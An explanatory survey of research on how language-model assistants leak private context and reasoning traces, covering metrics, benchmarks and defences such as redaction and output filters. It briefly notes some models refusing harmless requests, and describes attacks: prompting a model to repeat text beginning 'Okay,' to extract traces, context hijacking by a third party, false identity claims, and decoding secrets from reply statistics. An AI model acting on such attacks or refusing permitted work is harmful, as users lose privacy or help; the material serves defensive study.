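# Preventing language models from leaking private context and hidden reasoning

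## What needs protecting and how it gets out

A large language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. An assistant built on one may answer email, book appointments or fill in forms. To do this, it needs material that some people should not see: the user's personal data, the instructions of the business that runs the service, and the working notes that many models now write before they answer. Techniques for preventing leaks try to let the model use this material without revealing it to the wrong reader. Earlier studies mostly examined models' answers. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) examined the working notes and found them full of personal data copied from the prompt, even though the prompt included an instruction to write placeholders instead.

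### What a model holds during a request

The *context* is all the text a model receives for one request. It usually opens with a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions from the operator, the business that deploys the model in its product. Users don't normally see the system prompt. The rest is the conversation so far, any documents, the results of tools such as a calendar lookup, and memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions that the software pastes back in. These labels don't reliably show which text is sensitive. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes always-on assistants whose memory files mix credentials and personal identifiers with proprietary instructions. In the tests of personal assistants in *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the system prompt contains the user's entire profile.

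Before a reasoning model writes its *final answer* to the user, it writes a *reasoning trace*, in which it restates the task, tries approaches and checks results. Many papers call this trace the chain of thought. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, several recent models by default carry the reasoning from earlier turns into later ones. A detail that the model wrote down once in passing can therefore stay in the context for the rest of the session.

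As a language model reads and writes each word, it computes numbers called *activations*, which depend on everything in the context, including secrets. But most work on leaks protects text, because text is what people receive. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026), for instance, assumes an attacker who cannot inspect the model's internal states. Activations matter here only because some methods steer them to keep private data out of the reasoning trace, and because they shape the output in ways that can reveal a secret the model never states. Personal data that a model memorised in training is a separate problem, with its own attacks and remedies, and is outside this subject.

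### When a flow of information is a leak

A leak happens when private material reaches someone who should not have it. To decide who should have what, many researchers in this field use *contextual integrity*, a theory from the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum. She proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to deal with surveillance in public places, where older theories gave unsatisfactory answers. Under the theory, privacy depends on the norms of a setting, and people may gather and share information only in ways that suit the setting and follow its rules for distributing information.

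*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a later restatement, lists five things that must be specified before judging a flow of information: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality). Privacy in this sense does not require secrecy. For example, the US tax authority requires people to reveal their earnings, but on Nissenbaum's account they give up no privacy by complying, because that flow fits the norms.

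Whether a field in a user's profile is private depends on who receives it and for what purpose. Suppose an assistant holds a user's name, phone number, age (41), peanut allergy and medical history, and the user asks it to book a restaurant table and later to make a doctor's appointment. Bagdasarian and colleagues would treat both cases as having the same subject (the user), the same sender (the assistant) and the same condition for passing information (the other side requests it). Only the recipient and the purpose differ. If asked for the user's age, the assistant should give it to the doctor's office but not to the restaurant. It may share the allergy with both, but the rest of the medical history only with the doctor.

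Some cases are harder to judge. A restaurant with a minimum age, for example, could reasonably ask a customer's age. Bagdasarian and colleagues call defining privacy norms an open problem and instead use short directives, such as an instruction to share whatever can help with the task. Contextual integrity is also less useful for system prompts, because it concerns information about people. An operator who wants to hide its instructions from users needs only secrecy, which is a simpler requirement because the right behaviour is the same for every recipient.

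Nissenbaum's theory helps clarify what to count as a leak. Her flows run from one party to another, so when an assistant writes "the user's age is 41" in a trace that nobody reads, no one has received anything. Green and colleagues and Ahrend and colleagues nevertheless count private data in the trace as leakage, on the view that other people can often see the trace or extract it. Strictly speaking, such counts measure exposure, which is how much private data would be revealed if someone obtained the trace.

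### Exits and readers

Besides the user, a model's readers include third parties (such as the restaurant), the app's developer (often also the operator), and the provider (the company that runs the model). They also include overseers, the people or programs that check the model's conduct for the provider, the developer or an outside body.

| Exit | What can leave through it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
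| Final answer | Anything in the context, stated or implied | The user; a third party, if the assistant writes to one; the developer; the provider; overseers with access |
| Visible reasoning trace | Personal data and operator instructions repeated from the context | The developer; users, if the app displays it; whoever runs the model; overseers |
| Reasoning summary | Whatever survives the shortening | The developer; users, if the app displays it; the provider; overseers |
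| Tool calls | Form fields, search terms, message text | The third party whose service receives the call; the developer; overseers |
| Stored logs | A lasting copy of any of the above | Staff of the developer or provider; overseers; anyone who gains access later |
| Encrypted reasoning block | The reasoning, in locked form | The provider's systems; the developer stores it but cannot read it |
| Statistical patterns in harmless text | Clues to a value the model never states | A user, third party or anyone else who can collect replies and has studied the same model |

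Private data can get into the final answer by accident. Green and colleagues print a response from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to the restaurant case. In its trace, the model writes a placeholder instead of the user's age and concludes that a restaurant doesn't need to know it. The model declines to answer, but then starts reasoning again outside the trace and states that the user is 41. An attacker can also extract private data deliberately. The same researchers appended an instruction to repeat anything in the context that begins with a typical opening of a trace, such as "Okay,". This extracted personal data that a request for the system prompt had not.

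A model can send private data in a tool call before it gives its final answer. Once the assistant submits the restaurant's booking form, the restaurant has the data, regardless of what the model then tells the user. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, can make tool calls in the middle of the reasoning trace. A check that runs only on the final answer misses those calls.

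A developer who runs gpt-oss receives the raw reasoning trace. OpenAI advises against showing it to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's own instructions. With hosted models, the provider decides whether to release the trace. Anthropic never does. It returns a summary written by a different model, and for many models only if the developer requests it. Summaries are also optional at OpenAI and, according to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, for the Gemini models. All three companies also return the reasoning in encrypted form, though OpenAI does so when it is not storing the conversation. The developer sends this encrypted block back with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning, but only the provider's systems can decrypt it.

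Logs expose private information to more readers over time. In Ahrend and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may see the reply as it arrives, or may later reach stored traces and transcripts through monitoring, debugging or review tools. That person may have a legitimate job. But the user supplied a medical history for a doctor's appointment, and someone who reads it while debugging is a different recipient under a different transmission principle.

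Private context can also leak through statistical patterns in a model's ordinary replies. Fairoze and colleagues told eight commercial models to protect a number, sent them harmless, unrelated requests, and trained small models, or decoders, to guess the number from the replies. The commercial models refused every direct attempt to extract the number, but for two of them the best decoder recovered every two-digit number in the test. Word patterns, length and formatting all shift with what is in the context, so an observer needs only ordinary replies and a chance to study the same model beforehand. It isn't clear that contextual integrity can handle this kind of leak. Nissenbaum warns that privacy norms can't be applied to data without apparent meaning, such as mouse clicks, and the length of a reply seems to be data of that kind.

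### Four operations that are easy to confuse

*Context redaction* removes private information before the assistant reads anything. In the AirGapAgent design, a separate model receives the user's task and profile and passes on only the fields the task needs. For the restaurant, these are the name, phone number and allergy. The assistant that talks to the restaurant never receives the age, so it cannot reveal it by mistake or be tricked into revealing it by a restaurant posing as a clinic. The age also cannot appear in the trace or logs of that exchange, though the profile store and the selecting model still have it. For the doctor's appointment, the task requires the age and medical history, so the selecting model passes them on, and redaction then does not protect them at any of the exits.

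*Reasoning suppression* leaves the context unchanged and limits what private data appears in the trace. A developer can instruct the model to write placeholders, edit the trace, steer the activations, or train the model to leave private details out. In the editing method of Green and colleagues, the model finishes its reasoning, a detector replaces each piece of personal data with a placeholder, and the model then writes its answer from the edited version. In the restaurant case, a reader of the edited trace would learn that the assistant considered the user's age, but not what the age is. The age is still in the context, where the model can use it and anyone with access can read it. The placeholders had no effect on the answers of two models in that study, because those models took the data from the prompt instead of the trace. In the doctor's appointment case, the same edit can interfere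 with the answer, which needs the age.

An *output filter* is a program or second model that checks generated text before release. Ahrend and colleagues compare several kinds, from simple pattern rules to a language model acting as judge. In the restaurant case, the filter would detect the age and mask it, block the message or have the model write a new one. The restaurant would not see the age, but the filter would still process the full text, and an unfiltered copy may remain in the logs. A filter that recognises only the form of the data would also remove the age from the message to the doctor, where it is appropriate to share. The filter has to take the recipient into account to handle both bookings correctly.

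*Concealment* hides the trace without changing what the model reads or writes. The trace still contains the age and the medical history, but the provider shows only a summary of it or nothing. The age can still appear in the message to the restaurant, and the provider can still see the data. Only the developer and the user lose access to the trace, and the user already knew the age. Concealment is more useful for protecting the operator's instructions, which the user was not supposed to see, and providers have other reasons for using it. Anthropic's "redacted thinking" is concealment rather than redaction, despite its name. Anthropic's systems encrypt the reasoning on safety grounds, but the provider still holds the content.

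### Private data and evidence in the same text

The central difficulty is that reasoning traces accumulate private data but also provide evidence about the model's conduct. Green and colleagues read 100 cases of private data in traces and found that most were simple recollection. For example, when asked about the user's age, the model writes the age down and continues from there.

They also examined 100 cases in which private data had reached the answer, and could sort these failures by cause. In some, the model had misjudged what the task required. In others, it had assumed that anyone who asked could be trusted, or its reasoning had continued into the answer. These faults need different fixes. A restaurant that receives the user's age sees the same number whichever fault caused the leak, so an overseer needs the reasoning as well as the message to know which fault to fix.

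Measures that protect the trace can therefore make oversight harder. Reasoning suppression removes or rewrites part of the evidence, and training a model to do it may also teach the model to leave out other things. Concealment keeps the evidence intact but restricts it to the provider and those the provider gives access. This already limits outside research. Green and colleagues tested only open models, partly because many commercial services do not expose raw traces.

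## Measuring leakage in answers and in reasoning

To measure leakage, a tester puts invented private data into a model's context, gives the model a task and searches the output for the data. The tester has to decide beforehand who may receive each item, since that determines which disclosures count as leaks. The tester also needs to score the final answer and the reasoning trace separately, and to check that the model still completes the task.

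### Setting up the test

Green and colleagues used a language model to generate 20 user profiles, each with 26 fields ranging from name and age to medications and favourite food. They combined the profiles with eight scenarios, such as restaurant and medical bookings, and asked the model under test for one field at a time. This gave 4,160 test items (20 × 26 × 8), each labelled for whether the model should share the field. The utility score is the percentage of appropriate fields that the model shares, and the privacy score is the percentage of items in which it leaks nothing inappropriate. Both scores are needed to judge a model, because one that refused every request would score 100% on privacy and zero on utility.

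In that test, all the data belongs to the user. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) instead puts three people's records into the system prompt of an assistant for an organisation such as a hospital or a tax office. The three people are the logged-in user, a target whose data the user wants, and a bystander. The operator's rule lets the assistant disclose personal data only to the person it concerns, so giving the user their own social security number is correct, but giving them the target's is a leak.

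Agents that work across email, documents and calendars need rules for several recipients at once. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records whose each protected item is, what its value is and who must not receive it. It then has a language model judge the item from the standpoints of someone strict, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned about privacy, and keeps the item only if all three would object to sharing it. It also checks that the agent can complete the task without any protected item, since otherwise an agent could fail the test by doing what the user asked. These checks remove ambiguous cases, which makes the scores easier to trust but leaves out cases like the restaurant with a minimum age, where an assistant probably needs the most judgement.

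Refusals complicate the scoring. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, divide an agent's leakage rate by the share of scenarios it attempted. One agent in their study leaked in 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9% of them, so its leakage rate when it attempted the task was 18.8 / 0.581 = 32.4%. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) instead treats more refusals as better privacy. That is reasonable for its test, in which the model sees five people's details and is always asked to reveal someone's, but it would be misleading for an assistant that has to make bookings.

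The reasoning trace may need a stricter rule than the answer. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) includes an access-control test in which passwords must not appear anywhere in the output. Other confidential information must stay out of only the trace, presumably because an authorised user may receive it in the answer.

### Counting leaks

Ahrend and colleagues define two measures in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes:

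- Token recall = leaked sensitive tokens ÷ sensitive tokens in the prompt
- S_Priv = leaked sensitive tokens ÷ all tokens in the output

If the prompt contains 20 sensitive tokens and the model repeats five of them, token recall is 5/20 = 0.25, however long the output is. S_Priv divides by output length instead, so it is 5/200 = 0.025 for a 200-token output but 5/1,000 = 0.005 for a 1,000-token one. A reader learns the same five tokens either way, so the lower score reflects only the extra text. Since reasoning traces vary a lot in length, S_Priv is a poor way to compare how much different models expose. Pooling the trace with the answer causes a similar problem. If a 50-token answer contains the five tokens and follows a clean 950-token trace, S_Priv is 0.1 for the answer but 0.005 for the two together.

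S_Priv accounts for repetition. If the model wrote the same five tokens three times in a 200-token output, S_Priv would rise to 0.075, while recall would stay at 0.25 as long as it counts each planted token once. Both measures give a token from a job title the same weight as a token from a credit card number, so neither accounts for harm. "Recall" can also cause confusion because in tests of leak detectors it means the share of leaks the detector catches, so a high value is good.

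Most headline figures are cruder than either measure. They give the percentage of replies or traces that contain at least one private item, so a trace with one phone number counts the same as a trace with a whole profile.

Detecting leaks is also error-prone. Green and colleagues first searched for matching text, got several false positives, and switched to a language model that extracts personal data for comparison with the profile. Otroshi Shahreza used fixed matching rules and then had two language models judge a sample of the output. The judges agreed with the rules on about 95% of final answers, but on 85% and 74% of reasoning traces. Part of the gap arose because the judges counted as leaks details that the user's question had already mentioned, such as a diagnosis. Published leak rates are therefore less certain for traces than for answers.

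### Whether reasoning increases leakage

Green and colleagues tested 13 models, comparing ordinary models, ordinary models prompted to think step by step, and reasoning models. Reasoning usually raised utility, but it made answers more private in some models and less private in others. The reasoning model s1.1, built on Qwen 2.5 32B, scored 86% on utility and 68% on privacy, compared with 55% and 95% for the original. The reasoning version of the small Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the original on both.

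The same researchers also ran the models as web agents on shopping, Reddit and GitLab tasks from a benchmark called AgentDAM. The reasoning versions scored higher on privacy than the ordinary ones in every family except DeepSeek's, where the score fell from 96% to 94%. However, no model completed more than 42% of the tasks, and an agent that gets stuck has fewer chances to send anything private.

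The traces were a bigger problem. In the profile test, 19% to 78% of traces contained at least one private field, depending on the model, despite the instruction to write placeholders. The figure was about half for six of the eight reasoning models. Some of this exposure led to leaks. Reasoning text appeared in 5.55% of answers on average, and in 24.7% of cases an attack on the trace extracted at least one field that an attack on the system prompt had not.

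Ahrend and colleagues report a more uniform effect. They tested six models on 11 types of personal data, with 100 runs per type, and counted the runs in which the data reappeared in the output. Mean leakage was 52.3% with plain prompts and 86.3% with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 37.5% | 77.0% |
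| Claude Opus | 45.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 92.5% | 99.5% |

Part of the 34-point rise may come from a more insistent request rather than from the reasoning, because the two prompts differ in both. In the test, the user first gives the model an item, such as an email address, as part of a fictional study, and then asks for it. The plain prompt requests any relevant email addresses. The step-by-step prompt asks what the address is, tells the model to recall the earlier conversation, and requires a structured reply with a list of steps and a final answer.

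The model is also returning the user's own data to the user. This breaks the researchers' rule against restating personal data, but it is hard to call it a leak under contextual integrity. Some of the low scores with plain prompts may come from the model refusing a harmless request.

The "steps" are text that the prompt asks the model to write for the user, not the hidden reasoning of a closed model. In 35% of cases, o3 did not supply the steps and replied that it could not share its internal reasoning. The results are good evidence that asking a model to explain itself leads it to disclose more personal data, but weaker evidence about what happens when a model reasons privately and then gives a short answer.

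Both groups also varied how long the models could reason. Green and colleagues made three models reason for a fixed number of tokens. If a model ended its reasoning early, the software replaced the end marker with a phrase such as "But, wait", and it ended the reasoning once the model reached the limit. Raising the number of tokens from 175 to 1,050 improved the privacy of answers by 9.85 points on average, but the share of traces containing private data rose by 12.35 points. Utility fell by 7.8 points for one model and 3.5 for another, and fluctuated around its starting value for the third.

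With more reasoning, the models shared less overall, including less of what they should have shared. The researchers suggest that the inserted phrases lead models to reconsider earlier decisions, so reasoning that runs longer without them might not have the same effect. The experiment also used only three of the 20 profiles. Switching reasoning off also lowered the three models' utility, by 10.75 points on average.

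In the budget test of Ahrend and colleagues, mean leakage across five models rose from 38.9% with no reasoning to 57.3% at 138 tokens and 67.3% at 1,035. The rise after 138 tokens came entirely from o3, which went from 0% to 56.7%, and the researchers attribute this to small budgets cutting off o3's replies. Mean leakage for the other four models fell from 71.7% to 70.0% over the same range. A model fails this test as soon as it writes the requested item, which takes only a few tokens, so it isn't surprising that a longer budget made little difference. In the profile test, more reasoning gives the model more chances to mention data it could have left out.

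### Records that appear only in the trace

Otroshi Shahreza distinguishes leaks in the answer from "hidden leaks", in which a protected record appears in the reasoning trace but not in the answer. Each model received 630 requests to state the target's data directly, correct a wrong value, or translate, summarise or export records. Hidden leaks occurred in 3% to 49% of the replies in which the model finished reasoning within the token limit.

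| Model, with reasoning on | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the trace | Leak in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |

(Rounding explains totals that are off by one. The 70B version of Apertus rarely reasoned unless the test software started the trace for it. With that help, its hidden-leak rate was 20%.)

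The rate of hidden leaks is a poor guide to safety on its own. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, has a low rate mainly because it discloses the records in most of its answers. Olmo 3.1 32B Think almost never leaks in an answer, but half of its replies would expose a protected record to someone who could read the reasoning traces. Scoring only answers could also make a harmful change look like an improvement. When Qwen3 8B reasoned before answering, the share of its answers that leaked fell from 55% to 42%, but total exposure across answers and reasoning rose to 65%.

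Control tests suggest that these leaks come from the context. With no records in the prompt, none of the models in the table produced a protected record. When users asked for their own records, the matching rules found them in 85% to 100% of replies, so the rules work reasonably well. When users asked about something unrelated to anyone's data, such as the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think still restated other people's records in 32% of replies.

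A hidden leak can reach the user later if the software keeps old reasoning in the conversation. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by removing the target's record from the system prompt after the first reply, leaving it only in the earlier trace, and then asking the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did.

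Reasoning can also help a model check who is asking. In another test, the operator's rule allowed disclosure to a person's registered representative. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B gave the data to 96% of registered representatives, and the share of unregistered users who received it fell from 73% to 28%. But when a user claimed to be the representative while logged in as someone else, Qwen3 8B disclosed the data 91% of the time. Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1 32B Think compared the claimed identity with the logged-in one and disclosed data in at most 6% of such cases, while serving at least 81% of legitimate requests.

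The wording of a request can greatly affect how often a model leaks data, so a test with only direct requests can make a model look safer than it is. With reasoning off, Apertus 70B disclosed the target's data in response to 4% of direct requests, but 95% of requests in which the user supplied a wrong social security number or diagnosis and asked for a correction.

A model can disclose private information without copying any text, for example by giving a one-word reply when a user asks whether the target has a mental-health diagnosis. To tell disclosure from guessing, Otroshi Shahreza asked each such question about two records that differed only in one field, which changed the correct answer. Apertus 8B answered correctly for both records in 26% of pairs without reasoning and in 91% with it.

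Even a refusal can leak private information. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused the mental-health question for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis, but for only 25% of those who didn't. Token recall and S_Priv would both be zero for these answers.

### Results on models released in 2026

Much of the evidence about traces comes from older models. Green and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and Ahrend and colleagues studied models from 2024 and 2025. The effects of reasoning budgets or step-by-step prompts may not be the same size in current models. Otroshi Shahreza's more recent tests include two model families released in 2026, Apertus v1.5 and Gemma 4, but they cover only models that anyone can download. For the leading commercial models, outside researchers mostly have to judge what the model sends out.

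On that narrower measure, leakage is still common. Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace. In one, the agent must send a colleague the office supplies from a list that also contains personal shopping. The average leakage rate was 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and included all the required information in 81.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the required information in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. An automated search had selected the scenarios because they made other models leak, so the researchers use the rates to rank agents, not to estimate leakage in everyday use.

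Guo and colleagues included newer models in their tests, which covered 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail and Google Docs. Leakage in a single run ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background-check record it had found while doing the task. These are also stress tests. The researchers rewrote the instructions to make leaks more likely, for example by asking for a briefing that the recipient could understand without other documents, though they never asked for protected data outright. The same model's leakage could differ by more than 10 points depending on the agent framework, the software around the model.

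The agents protected obvious identifiers much better than ordinary personal details. Average leakage was 17.1% for credit card information and 29.4% for social security numbers, compared with 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Ahrend and colleagues had found a similar pattern in older models. Under step-by-step prompts, those models repeated 98.3% of less sensitive items, such as names and job titles, but 55% of card and social security numbers. A test that planted only card numbers would therefore underestimate how much an assistant leaks. Running each task only once would also underestimate leakage. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share of tasks with a leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

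## Removing private data before the model sees it

Redacting private data from the context is safer than instructing the model not to reveal it, because the model cannot copy a detail it never received. But it is hard to decide, before the task begins, which details the model will need.

### From profile to finished message

Redaction software selects the fields a task needs and withholds the rest. It then replaces any identifiers among those fields with placeholders. After the model answers, a trusted component puts the real values back. This component is software the user already relies on to hold the data, such as a program on their phone or the developer's server.

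Suppose the user who wants a restaurant table and a doctor's appointment is called Jane Smith, and her medical history consists of asthma.

| Stage | Restaurant | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Stored profile | Name: Jane Smith. Phone: 555-0142. Age: 41. Allergy: peanuts. History: asthma. | The same |
| After selection | Name: Jane Smith. Phone: 555-0142. Allergy: peanuts. | All five fields |
| What the model reads | Name: NAME_1. Phone: PHONE_1. Allergy: peanuts. | Name: NAME_1. Phone: PHONE_1. Age: 41. Allergy: peanuts. History: asthma. |
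| What the model writes | A table for two at 7 p.m. for NAME_1, please. One guest has a peanut allergy. Phone: PHONE_1. | NAME_1, aged 41, would like an appointment about her asthma. She is allergic to peanuts. Phone: PHONE_1. |
| What the recipient gets | A table for two at 7 p.m. for Jane Smith, please. One guest has a peanut allergy. Phone: 555-0142. | Jane Smith, aged 41, would like an appointment about her asthma. She is allergic to peanuts. Phone: 555-0142. |

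The name and phone number can become placeholders because the model only has to copy them into the right place. The allergy has to stay readable, since a model given ALLERGY_1 can't answer a question about the menu. In the doctor's case, placeholders keep Jane's name from the company that runs the model, but the company still learns that someone aged 41 has asthma. A rarer illness might identify her.

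The trusted component keeps the list that links NAME_1 to Jane Smith. It should restore a value only in messages to the recipient it selected that value for. Otherwise, if an attacker persuades the model to send PHONE_1 to a stranger, the component will fill in the real number.

### Selecting fields before contact with a third party

AirGapAgent uses a language model for the selection step. Bagdasarian and colleagues designed it to resist *context hijacking*, in which a third party invents a situation to justify a disclosure. In one of their examples, the restaurant claims that aliens have invaded and that the assistant must reveal the user's age to save the Earth. An assistant with the full profile would have to recognize that the story is false, but the selecting model never reads the story because it works only from the user's request and profile.

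Selecting which data to reveal takes two prompts. The first is an instruction to explain, for each field name, whether the task justifies revealing that field. The second contains those explanations, the profile, and an instruction to return the permitted data.

The researchers compared this design with an assistant that held the whole profile, and tested both with ordinary questions and hijacking attempts. Utility again measures how much appropriate information the assistant shares, and privacy measures how much inappropriate information it withholds.

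| Model and design | Utility, ordinary | Privacy, ordinary | Utility, hijacking | Privacy, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, full profile | 98.9% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4, full profile | 79.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 88.9% | 86.8% |

These models are long out of date, and Gemini Ultra also produced the labels for what was appropriate to share, which probably raised its own scores. A withheld field is protected whichever model is used, but how well the fields are chosen depends on the model. Across all fields and tasks in these tests, private fields were withheld 90% of the time on average, but the user's age was withheld only 50% of the time.

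The selecting model also needs a specific task. When the researchers gave it only a broad area, such as "recommend", instead of a specific task, such as finding a film for tonight, average privacy fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The remaining fields can reveal missing ones. For example, an email address made up of the user's first name and surname reveals both and may suggest the user's gender.

Sometimes the selecting model withholds too much, as when a doctor asks about Jane's lifestyle, which her request never mentioned. AirGapAgent can then ask Jane to approve the extra field. This recovers some of the lost utility, but it interrupts her, and a dishonest third party could try to deceive her instead of deceiving the assistant.

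### When redaction removes what the task needs

Asking for one more field helps little when the task is to work on the private text itself, as when someone wants a job application based on their CV. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) measured how much quality is lost in such cases. It used 237 real requests that people had sent to ChatGPT or GPT-4, and a language model judged whether each new response was at least as good as the original. GPT-4o mini met that standard for 88.2% of the requests when it saw them in full and 77.2% when the private details were blacked out.

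PAPILLON recovers much of this loss by splitting the work between two models. A small model on the user's own machine reads the full request and writes a new prompt without the private details. A stronger remote model answers that prompt, and the local model combines the answer with the original request. For Jane's appointment, the local model might ask for "a short message requesting an appointment for an adult with a long-term condition and a food allergy", then add her details to the draft. Because the local model rewrites the text instead of filling in placeholders from a list, it can fit a detail smoothly into a sentence but can also get it wrong.

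With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o mini as the remote one, PAPILLON met the quality standard for 85.5% of requests, and 7.5% of the private items reached the remote model. However, Llama alone met the standard for 81.5% of requests without sending anything out. The remote model added four percentage points, or about nine requests out of 237. Human raters agreed with the judge on only 65% to 71% of a sample of comparisons, so the gain is too small to rely on.

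The local model is also the weak point for privacy. With Mistral Small in that role, 27.4% of private items got through, because it removed people's names more reliably than nationalities or company names. Local models also removed too much or changed the request. In one case, a request to rewrite an email became a question about cheap transport. The value of the split depends on how far local models lag behind rented ones. Both kinds have changed since 2024, so the tests would need to be repeated with current models.

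### Checking each disclosure before an agent acts

An agent that searches email and notes as it works collects data that nobody could have selected in advance. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrivacyChecker, which leaves this data in the context and checks what the agent is about to send. This check makes the same selection as redaction, but later, though it isn't redaction in the strict sense.

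PrivacyChecker is a prompt that tells the model to list every flow of information in the task, using the five elements of contextual integrity. The model decides whether to allow each flow, gives a short reason, and then writes a message using only the approved data. For the restaurant, one entry might be: "Sender: Jane's assistant. Recipient: restaurant. Subject: Jane. Type: age. Condition: table booking. Share: no, the booking does not require it."

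When asked directly, a model identified private information as sensitive 98% of the time, but it leaked some in 33.1% of cases when it acted. Its reasoning before those leaks rarely mentioned privacy. PrivacyChecker therefore makes the model consider privacy before it writes. Across 493 cases, it reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale of 0 to 3.

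Writing the judgements down reduced leaks, especially for a weaker model. Qwen3 14B with reasoning off leaked in 15.9% of cases when it wrote out its judgements and in 30.6% when it didn't. But the test scored only the final action, and a written list of private information could itself expose data in the reasoning trace or the logs.

Wang and colleagues read the 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked. In 18, the model had wrongly approved the disclosure. In another 11, it had correctly decided against sharing the item but shared it anyway. If a redaction step had removed those items before the model saw them, the model couldn't have leaked them.

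The researchers then gave OpenAI's o3 working Gmail and Notion accounts. Without PrivacyChecker, it leaked in 26.3% of cases. With it, the rate fell to between 5.3% and 8.7%, depending on where they placed the check, and was lowest when the agent had to call a separate checking tool before sending an email. In tests where two agents wrote to each other, leakage with the check in place rose from 6.7% with two tools to 16.7% with three, although the three-tool test had only 36 cases.

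### Memory that serves many requests

An assistant with long-term memory has to choose which stored facts to use for each request. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses 10 fictional users with an average of 147 facts each and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. On average, about 7 of a user's facts were necessary for a task and 84 were improper to share. The researchers left the rest unscored as ambiguous.

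The violation score is the percentage of facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where it shouldn't, so small risks add up. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% risk per attempt, the probability over five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

GPT-5's violation score was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running every prompt five times raised it to 25.1%. The model shared 56.6% of the facts that the tasks required. GPT-4o had a lower violation score, 14.8%, but shared only 43.9% of the required facts. Qwen3 32B had a violation score of 69.1% and shared 57.6% of the required facts. Prompts that stressed privacy made GPT-5 reveal fewer improper facts, but also fewer necessary ones.

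The models usually found the right subject area but shared too much from it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it gave 81.7% of the necessary financial details, but over five runs it also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. A redaction rule has to select individual facts, because releasing all financial facts to financial offices would also share too much.

All the memories were in the prompt during these tests, so the scores measure how well the models chose what to share, not the effect of redaction. In one experiment that does bear on redaction, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts constant and gradually added ones that were improper to share. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while the proportion of necessary facts it passed on stayed the same. The extra memories added risk without helping the task, which is a good argument for withholding them from the model.

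Later work has tried both training and stricter access. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents SELFCI, a training method that kept a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's violation score below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained model. However, the private facts remain in the context, and the protection depends on the model behaving as trained. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking that the audience is authorised to see a memory before adding it to the context, so that the protection doesn't depend on the model.

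### Credentials and access rules in system prompts

*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, published by OWASP, a software security non-profit, tells developers to keep credentials and database connection details out of system prompts. It also says they should not treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

A model can use a password-protected service without having the password in its context. To book a table for Jane, it only has to produce a request such as "book_table, name NAME_1, 7 p.m.". Ordinary software then adds the password and sends the request to the booking service. An attacker who extracts the entire context therefore doesn't get the password.

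Access rules should also be in ordinary software. OWASP says the underlying risk is that applications leave session management and authorisation checks to the model, and considers disclosure of the prompt's wording less important. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, Qwen3 8B usually accepted users' false claims to be a registered representative. A conventional access check would look up who had logged in and fetch only the records that person may see. It would not read the conversation, so a false claim there would have no effect.

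The operator's remaining instructions, such as the tone to use or the topics to avoid, have to stay in the prompt because the model needs them. Hiding their exact wording achieves little because, as OWASP notes, an attacker can work out many of the restrictions by using the application and watching how it responds. Operators should write these instructions assuming that users will learn what they contain.

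### Sensitive conclusions from harmless fragments

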